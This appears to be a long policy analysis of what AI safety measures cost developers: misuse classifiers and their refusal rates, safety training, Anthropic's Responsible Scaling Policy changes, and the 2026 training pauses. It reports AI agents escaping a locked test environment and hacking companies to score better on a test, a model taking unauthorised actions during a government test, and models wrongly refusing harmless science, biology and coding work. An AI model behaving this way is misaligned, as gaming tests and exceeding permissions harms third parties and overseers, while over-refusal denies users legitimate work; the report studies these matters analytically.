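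Their more interesting results come from unplanned, exploratory analyses. The strongest predictor was the rival's last move. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. But some pairs may be more reckless than others, which would make rivals' choices look alike even if neither player was reacting to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows for such differences, and in it the odds ratio drops to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

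The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. If both players had just chosen Safe, each full step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. The p-value is 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern reverses, and players in front are slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Choosing Unsafe is the only way to get ahead in this game, so the players in front tend to be those more willing to take risks, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind.

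For a developer considering a binding commitment, the most relevant result is how players reacted to their rival's last move. This reaction gives some support to models in which one developer's restraint leads its rivals to show restraint too, and to pledges that apply only while the other side keeps to them. The support is indirect because no player could make a commitment. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition.

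The experiment also can't show how much safety slows a company, since the rules fixed the advantage of Unsafe development at half a step per round. It does show how people react once they believe such an advantage exists. It is hard to say whether a company would react the same way. The players had two minutes for each decision and could earn a bonus of at most £5. A board, lawyers and staff who object could make a company more careful, but its investors may withdraw if it falls behind. The same few developers compete for years, so they have more reason than strangers to build a reputation. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

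In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game. Human players chose Unsafe 56% of the time over the first five rounds, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. They also ran races with three to five players and found no consistent change in unsafe play as the number of players grew. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last than when it led (33% against 20%), but it took more risks when leading if the prompt described its executive as fond of risk.

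These results are weak evidence of how companies behave, and perhaps even of how the models do. When Pham and colleagues tested whether one small model understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. It also played differently when they changed which letter stood for Safe.

### What it costs to screen for misuse

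A misuse classifier automatically screens requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic built its "constitutional classifiers" mainly to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A prototype resisted thousands of hours of attempts to get around it, but it needed a lot of computing power and refused too many harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the next version had lower computing costs, adding 23.7% to those of the same model without classifiers, and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points over that model.

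In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the computing overhead much further. Their system begins with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal signals that the model already produces while answering. The probe adds almost no computation, so it can check all traffic. It passes about 5.5% of that traffic to a larger classifier, which helps make the final decision. They ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025 and compared it with three earlier designs.

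| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

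If the older design adds 23.7% overhead, the newest adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's own estimate of roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the classifier would be larger relative to the model it protects.

Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but much of that drop must come from something other than the new design, perhaps different traffic or looser settings. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073%. The new design's rate was about a third lower, and two of the designs in between refused even less. Cunningham and colleagues all work at Anthropic and were measuring their own product. The last figure in the table is also very uncertain, because it is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts.

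Screening adds little waiting time. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) estimate in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* that a small screening model could finish its check in a millisecond or less on a chip they have designed but not yet built. That is 38 to 39 times faster than on a current Nvidia chip, but even the Nvidia chip would need only about 40 milliseconds.

The total overhead of safeguards may not fall even if classifiers use less computing power, because developers keep adding other safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring the model for signs of misaligned behaviour whenever customers let the model use tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing overhead of this monitoring as "significant" but gives no figure.

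### Who gets refused

An average refusal rate is a poor measure of how much safeguards hinder people in the fields they cover. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first-generation classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes while blocking as many attacks, so a developer can reduce wrongful refusals by using more computing power.

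Anthropic accepted many more refusals when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by the firm Vals AI, which scored the model once with a weaker model answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but it lowered the score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond from 93.2% to 55.6% and moved the model from second place to 94th. Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the long practical tasks in another test.

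Anthropic chose these broad safeguards to release the model sooner. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for more precise ones would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". To some extent, a developer can therefore meet the same commitment earlier by accepting more wrongful refusals. By August, Anthropic had cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests, although the filter still blocked professional biology research. In cybersecurity, Anthropic had meanwhile added a stricter classifier after the US government objected to a weakness in the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier flagged more harmless coding requests.

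Anthropic also saved time by hiding a safeguard. One of Fable 5's filters limited help with developing advanced AI models, and users weren't told when this happened. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, "which takes time to get right", whereas a hidden one could ship quickly with few mistakes. Users objected, and within days Anthropic apologised and made the filter visible.

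Outside tests suggest that the extra refusals of stricter models don't always add much safety. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes an experiment in which three Claude models screened biological sequences, some harmless and some coding for toxins. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins, a difference that could be due to chance, but only 7% of the harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 avoided wrongful refusals but also refused none of the toxins, so it offered no protection of this kind.

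### Reasoning lost in safety training

Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests by themselves, and this training can make a model worse at other things. Researchers call this loss a safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score stays level or rises.

Safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning ability. *Safety Tax* (2025) used a set of plain refusals to train two models that had already learned to reason step by step. Their accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 15.2 and 14.6 percentage points. A gentler set of safety examples reduced reasoning ability less but also improved safety less.

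Later work attributes part of the damage to the training examples, which usually come from another model or from people and so don't resemble the model's own reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting the examples to match the model's style before training on them. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than with the original refusals, and 21.2% higher with a second set of examples, while the models stayed as safe. These gains are relative to models already damaged by ordinary safety training, so they don't show that the loss of accuracy was eliminated. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier remedies still left a slight loss. *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) describes a method meant to avoid this loss by rewarding the model for answers that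 a program can check and by choosing training examples of moderate difficulty.

These experiments probably overstate how much capability safety training removes at the leading companies. They add safety training to a finished model in a single step, whereas OpenAI reports alignment improvements to GPT-6 Astra at several stages, from its first training data to the grading of its work later in training. OpenAI found that Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. This comparison doesn't measure the loss either, because Astra is a more capable model and might have done better still without safety training. Even a real loss need not slow development, because a developer's own researchers could use a version without the extra training, unless its commitments also cover internal use.

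### Testing before release

Testing safeguards takes skilled people, but the cost is small for a company of this size. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that outside testers spent 1,736 hours trying to break their newest system, which is less than one person's working year. At an assumed $200 an hour, this work would cost about $350,000, and ten testers could do it in a little over four weeks. More testers could finish sooner, although the fault these testers found took 30 hours to discover, and developers need time to fix whatever testers find.

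Building the safeguards takes more resources from the rest of the company. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It has not published how many people it moved or what they had been working on. If they came from capability research, preparing for the launch slowed development even though it didn't use more chips.

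Some tests also delay a developer's own researchers. OpenAI introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation" for Astra and similar models before internal use, but did not disclose how long it takes. At the trend rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, each week that the evaluation stopped all research would set OpenAI back 0.27 points. The real loss should be smaller, since researchers can keep working with the previous model.

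### From serving costs to research time

A classifier that adds 23.7% to the cost of serving customers slows research only if it takes computing power that would otherwise have gone to research, and it doesn't slow research by the same 23.7%. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) gives a developer the same starting split as in the race model, of 50% of computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The pace of research again follows the square root of the computing power it gets.

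If the developer serves as many customers as before and takes all the extra computing power from research, the first-generation classifiers cut the research share from 50% to 39.3%, because they need 23.7% of 45%, or 10.7% of the total. The pace falls to √(39.3 ÷ 50), or 89% of what it was, and the developer finishes the 18-month stretch in Gan's race model about six weeks late. Within about a year, Anthropic's engineers reduced the overhead to 1%, which lowers the research share only to 49.55% and delays the developer by a day and a half.

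Even the six-week figure is close to a worst case for that classifier. Gan cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. Applied only to the spending on customers, the same 23.7% overhead would take at most 6.4% of the total. If all the computing power not used for customers had been going to research, the pace would fall by about 4.5%, compared with 11% in the first calculation.

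The developer could also raise prices or serve fewer customers instead of cutting research. Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool", so it can move chips between customers and research, and it has said that demand usually exceeds what it can supply. Some of the classifier's overhead therefore probably falls on customers and some on research, in proportions only the company knows.

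Monitoring a developer's own AI agents differs from monitoring customers' traffic because those agents do the research. OpenAI already runs an internal system similar to its monitoring of customers' use of Astra. If such internal monitoring increased the computing needed for all research by 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, research would slow by 2.4% and the developer in Gan's model would finish about eight days late. That is more than five times the delay from a classifier with a 1% computing overhead on customers' traffic, even if all the computing for the classifier were taken from research.

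## Developers' own safety commitments and pauses, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's researchers prioritized their misuse classifiers largely because the company's published Responsible Scaling Policy called for strong protection against misuse. The policy also contained the best-known promise by any AI company to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic kept that promise for 29 months and dropped it in February 2026. Later that year it paused or delayed its work several times anyway, and OpenAI paused once.

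The promise's effect on the pace of development is hard to measure because no pause under it became public, and the pauses that did become public came after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

### A promise with an exit

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and later described it as a set of if-then commitments. Each higher level of capability required a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above for later, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

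The pause followed from this rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always let the company loosen its restrictions in some circumstances, and the second version broadened them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, traces this history. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was racing so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, of October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.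 Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate. Anthropic had several strong, close rivals, so the second version's condition would probably not have been hard to meet.

Anthropic also adjusted smaller requirements and keeps a public log of the changes (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, when it first put ASL-3 safeguards into force, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic announced both changes and had reasons for them, but a developer that writes its own rules can avoid a delay by changing them.

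By early 2026, Anthropic's models were approaching the stricter thresholds in its safety policy. On 10 February, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, but conceded that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, and crossing the next one could have forced a pause. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after making the determination.

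### What the company still promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The unconditional commitments are mostly protections Anthropic already had, such as ASL-3. Security strong enough to keep out state hackers moved to the recommendations.

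Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats the argument that total risk depends on all developers together. It says that if one developer stopped while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quoted an executive who made the point more bluntly, seeing no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

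The Edge Singapore reported that Anthropic's promise to delay potentially dangerous development no longer applies if it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Williams and Freund similarly read the new policy as starting from a lower level of protection, with Anthropic adding more if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force from July 2026, still contains commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguards that work better and cost about the same.

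A commitment to delay only while ahead can use up a developer's lead but can't put it behind its competitors. It will also seldom apply. Fable 5.2 was alone at the top of the Epoch index for at most a few weeks in November, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as a significant lead.

Other developers had already made their safety commitments conditional on what competitors did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the danger. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was looser. It presented the company's safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company's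 own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic's old clause was similar to OpenAI's because a strict standard applied until rivals' actions gave Anthropic a reason to relax it. Its new policy is closer to Google DeepMind's, since the strict standard applies only once others accept it or Anthropic is far enough ahead.

### Why Anthropic's own adviser wanted the pledge gone

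Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest account of the old policy's effects inside Anthropic. He helped METR devise and promote such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy, so he knows the details but also has a stake in how people judge the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that the pledge produced gains while its targets were within reach but did harm once they were not.

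The clearest gain was resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached its current level of resistance without something very much like the policy. Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems fast and cheap. Other staff had to handle complaints about wrongful refusals, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and get the cloud companies that resell the models to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views on what was dangerous, but they cooperated because the goal was public and the leadership backed it. Karnofsky is still unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

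He is less positive about security. The policy led Anthropic to build security capacity faster, which he thinks was good, but it also concentrated effort on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data can leave the company's systems at once. He worries that this drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Staff also did not agree on the goal, as some thought ASL-3 meant stopping a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing a model, while others had something much easier in mind.

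Karnofsky's strongest objection concerns the levels above ASL-3. People at Anthropic generally understood these to require protection against state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that security in time without pausing development, "potentially for years", or restricting models so severely that the effect would be similar. He cites a RAND study's finding that no one could yet achieve its highest level of model security, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

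A pause of that length would set a developer back in a different way from any safeguard discussed so far. At the trend rate, a developer that halted for a single year would forgo a gain of 14 points on the Epoch index, nearly three times the margin by which Fable 5.2 beat the previous record.

The prospect of such a pause affected Anthropic before any model reached the threshold. Declaring that a model had reached it could have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But he found that the requirements distorted its risk assessments and made sensible planning difficult, because staff could either pursue long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline never arrived.

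He also did not expect a lone pause to persuade anyone. He describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot yet show that it is dangerous. Anthropic entered it in May 2025, when it adopted ASL-3 because it could not make a good enough case that the risk of helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that stopped work in the grey zone would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He believes some developers near the frontier would treat its absence as an opportunity.

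That last belief matters most for the race models described earlier. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader should slow down if it thinks its rival has more than about a one in six chance of following. Karnofsky in effect puts the chance lower for at least one rival, and even one developer that keeps racing may undo the benefit of slowing down.

### The charge of broken trust

Williams and Freund first viewed the change rather negatively, then more positively. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. In their view, the company could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, which they consider the honest one. They also value the new list of dated safety goals that came with the change, and the new risk reports, which are due every three to six months and also cover models Anthropic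 uses only internally if those pose significant extra risk.

They worry about losing the pledge's indirect effects. It raised the reputational risk of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning. A report that the risk is too high, with a justification for going ahead anyway, won't have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will weaken their commitments as Anthropic did, but without adopting the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

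The pressure Karnofsky describes arose because Anthropic both measured the danger and faced a penalty that depended on the result. Anthropic relieved that pressure by removing the penalty. It could instead have kept the penalty and had someone else measure the danger. Karnofsky does not explore this option very far, and it would not have helped with safeguards that nobody knew how to build. Anthropic has since moved a little in this direction with a revision in April 2026, which gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

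One of the angrier critics, replying to Karnofsky's post, recounts more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic staff said that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to the thresholds. The critic had repeatedly told staff that no company could meet the standard on state-backed hackers in time, and says they dismissed the warning. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that. He also says he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through, which he offers as evidence that the company could not revise the policy at will.

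Both sides have a point about how binding the pledge was. It caused a year of internal argument, which few ordinary company policies would do. But the outside penalty for dropping it was bearable. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record nine months later.

The abandoned threshold, one of two capability thresholds that worried Karnofsky, was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which Anthropic had interpreted as two years of progress in one. By October, sooner than most people would have guessed, METR was estimating that AI had sped up progress by about that much.

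METR's finding doesn't prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Version 3.4 sets it at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress in overall capabilities achieved without significant help from AI. METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, and researchers may already have had some help from AI during its baseline period. If Anthropic did cross the threshold, the old pledge would have left it to choose between a very long pause and using the escape clause. Version 3.4 instead calls for ambitious security research, complete records of internal AI development, regular tests of the models' alignment and a risk report reviewed by an outside expert, and it allows development to continue in the meantime.

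### The slowdowns of 2026

Anthropic's public position after February was that all AI developers should slow down together. In June it called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing but argued, according to Quartz (2026), that a pause by one developer would only change who leads. Three months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves its models. In practice, both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down somewhat unilaterally.

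| Developer and period | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until June 2026 | Until safeguards were ready | General access to Mythos-class models | Development |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two weeks | Some training | Other training |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Several weeks | Training of some unreleased models | Sales of existing models |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Not disclosed | General release of new frontier models | Work on misuse classifiers |
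| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Not disclosed | Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited use and testing |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | At least six weeks | Pretraining of the next model | Other research and sales |
| Anthropic, trial announced in November 2026 | 14 days per model | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | Research with older models |

The first delay ended in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with the broad filters described earlier. This was strictly a release delay, since development continued while customers waited.

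The summer pauses went further because they stopped training. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the breach had forced the company to pause training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) says that pause lasted two weeks. It also describes Anthropic's pause, which followed two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. The model kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after finding evidence of a live internet connection.

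Both companies used the time to change how they supervise models. OpenAI introduced monitoring that should alert its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and stop the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to break out of a test, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. The time spent on such work should be attributed to poor safeguards at least as much as to caution, because a developer whose agents are breaking into other companies may have to stop work regardless of what it has promised.

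The autumn measures were different, since Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the main one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Some reports confused this delay with a separate decision about releases. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) wrote that the six-week delay applied to a release, but also quoted Amodei's descriptions of the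 other delays. Anthropic had held new models back from general release because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

The January condition is in effect a conditional pause rule under which Anthropic does no pretraining until security and alignment reach a higher standard. Anthropic set that standard itself, did not publish a test for it, and can decide alone that it has met it. Commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) disagreed about whether the pause meant anything. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, racing ahead in secret would be so flagrant that an insider would expose it. The second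 argument has some force, because the announcement exposed Anthropic to a risk of reputational damage that a quiet internal decision would have avoided.

### How much time Anthropic lost

Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If all development had stopped for those six weeks, Anthropic would have lost the 1.6 to 3.2 index points worked out earlier. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Two to three days would be about 0.1 points.

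The two estimates differ because Lifland assumes that research continues during the delay. Researchers can use the time and the chips to run experiments and train existing models further, and the delayed run then benefits from what they learned. Lifland's estimate seems closer for development speed, since Anthropic has announced no general halt to research. Amodei's may be closer for when customers get the next model, if pretraining was really ready to begin in November.

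The 14-day trial also costs less than its length suggests. During the wait, researchers still have the previous model, so they lose only the difference between the two:

days lost = days waited × (1 − 1/k)

where k is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If the new model makes research 10% faster, a 14-day wait costs 1.3 days. If it doubles the speed, the wait costs seven. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes the generous assumption that nothing at all happens during each wait, and still finds that six generations of models would buy only 84 days, which he considers absurdly little given the danger. Lifland's model gives less again. If Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later,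 and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

The same formula applies to the limit on internal use. If that limit lasted six weeks and the model would have made research 10% faster, Anthropic lost about four days of research progress. Both numbers are hypothetical, because the company has disclosed neither. Delays of this kind set a developer back further as AI does more of the research.

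Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work is less conspicuous than its pretraining delay but may slow it more. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from the teams that do reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models efficiently). If they made up a tenth of the capability researchers, and research speed varies with the square root of staff numbers, the rule Gan applies to computing power, development would run about 5% slower and lose roughly 0.7 points a year. Based on Lifland's estimate of the pretraining delay's effect, the loss of staff would set Anthropic back more than the delay within two months. A tenth is a guess, though, and AI may now do part of the work these people leave behind. Anthropic had also been moving roughly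 150 engineers to security since April, but they came from product teams, so their absence probably slowed work on features more than research.

### Records set after pausing

Neither company fell behind on the Epoch index after its summer pause. OpenAI reached the top of the index with GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic did so with Fable 5.2 in November. Both models scored above Fable 5, which Anthropic had released before the pauses.

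The pauses may still have set developers back. A pause of three to six weeks, which is one reading of Anthropic's "several", would lower a model's score by at most about three points even at Anthropic's recent pace, too little to distinguish from noise in a single model's score. Without the pause, Anthropic might have released a model that scored one to three points higher, or the same model several weeks sooner, and the public record would look much the same. A few more weeks with the top-scoring model would have been valuable in a year when records fell so quickly.

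The pause may also not have affected Fable 5.2 at all. Anthropic described the affected models only as unreleased, and a model released in early November could have finished its main training before the summer. In that case, the effect would appear in a later model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra so soon after its own pause that most of the training must have come earlier, so the effect of that pause would also appear in a later model.

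The pauses also roughly overlapped. If Anthropic stopped for four weeks and OpenAI for two, Anthropic lost only two weeks relative to its closest rival. For one summer, two of the leading developers paused almost as they would have under a common rule, but only because both had similar accidents at about the same time. We can't infer from either record what would happen to a developer that stopped while its rivals worked normally.

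METR's finding has the same limitation. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled over a year that included a training pause, which suggests that the pause slowed researchers much less than AI sped them up. But AI would have sped them up without the pause too, so the doubling doesn't show how much the pause slowed Anthropic.

Revenue is an even poorer guide. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, when the pause took place, but customers were paying for models it had already finished. Delaying a model can only hurt sales after the date it would otherwise have been released. For the same reason, the pause probably doesn't explain why Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter. The government's suspension of Fable 5 in June and the model's many refusals are more likely explanations.

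ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day in November that Amodei announced the pretraining delay. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and a single day's movement can have many causes, so the rise is weak evidence that investors liked the delay. But it does count against the idea that any voluntary slowdown immediately cuts off a developer's access to capital.

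Developers can delay releases while still developing models very quickly, as they did in the autumn. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. Some of the models that frightened these employees had not yet been released to customers.

### Does caution attract staff and pull rivals along?

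Amodei believes that commitments bring benefits that offset their drawbacks. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", responsible practices attract talented people and customers, and rivals adopt the same practices to compete. He says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of a particular practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few have done so. He concedes that this effect is stronger when Anthropic leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field.

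This is an interested party's recollection of private conversations. Anthropic was also growing extremely fast and raising enormous sums while it recruited these people, and candidates who turn down another company have an incentive to give the nobler explanation. A better test would compare how many candidates accepted offers from Anthropic and from its rivals before and after February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its most famous commitment. If commitments attract staff, Anthropic's advantage should have shrunk after that date. Anthropic would have its own figures for this comparison.

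More is known about whether rivals adopt similar commitments. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them. Anthropic's example had real influence, but it doesn't explain all of this. Karnofsky and METR were promoting the idea to companies from the start, so some might have adopted it without Anthropic. Developers also now need such documents to comply with the laws.

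Publishing a framework also takes little effort. Rivals have been slower to copy practices that demand more, judging by the very low scores for protecting model weights in Wang and colleagues' study, although those scores cover only the first 15 months after Anthropic published its policy. The scores fit Karnofsky's revised view better than his original hope that companies would compete over the text of their policies. He now expects them to compete over visible results, such as the quality of a risk report, and only where some company has employees who believe in the work. He doesn't expect any leading developer to slow down significantly because of such a policy.

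The summer pauses only partly fit Amodei's theory. Nolan observes that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, roughly as Amodei predicts. But OpenAI announced its pause before Anthropic did, and each company was responding to misbehaviour by its own models. If either company led the other to be more cautious, it was OpenAI, which had the weaker reputation for caution. A company's example can also lower other developers' standards, which is why Williams and Freund worry about how they will respond to Anthropic's retreat from its pledge.

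The evidence that employees care about the issue is stronger than the evidence that they choose employers based on it. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which some in the industry credited with the summer pauses. The signatories asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow every leading developer at once, rather than asking their own employers to stop alone.

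## Outside bodies with the power to stop a developer

When Anthropic and OpenAI paused training in 2026, their own managers decided when to stop and when to start again. An external veto right gives that decision to a body that doesn't run the company, such as a trust, a nonprofit parent or a government. A veto can delay a developer even if its holder never uses it.

### What a veto costs before anyone uses it

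Some of the delay is certain, because the holder has to examine a model before deciding. The rest depends on how often the holder refuses and how long the developer then needs to fix the problem:

average delay = review time + (chance of refusal × rework time)

In an invented example, a reviewer spends 14 days on each new model and sends one in five back for changes, which take six weeks. If no other work proceeds in the meantime, the developer loses an average of 14 + (0.2 × 42) = 22.4 days per model, or about 0.9 points on the Epoch index at the trend rate. The delay is 14 days for four models in five and 56 days for the other, so a company that has promised customers a date has to allow for 56 days.

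Few developers would stop all work for that long. If the veto covers only release, research can continue without delay. If it also covers internal use, the loss follows the same formula as in Anthropic's 14-day trial. A developer that waits 22.4 days loses two days of progress if the model makes research 10% faster, and 11 days if it doubles the speed.

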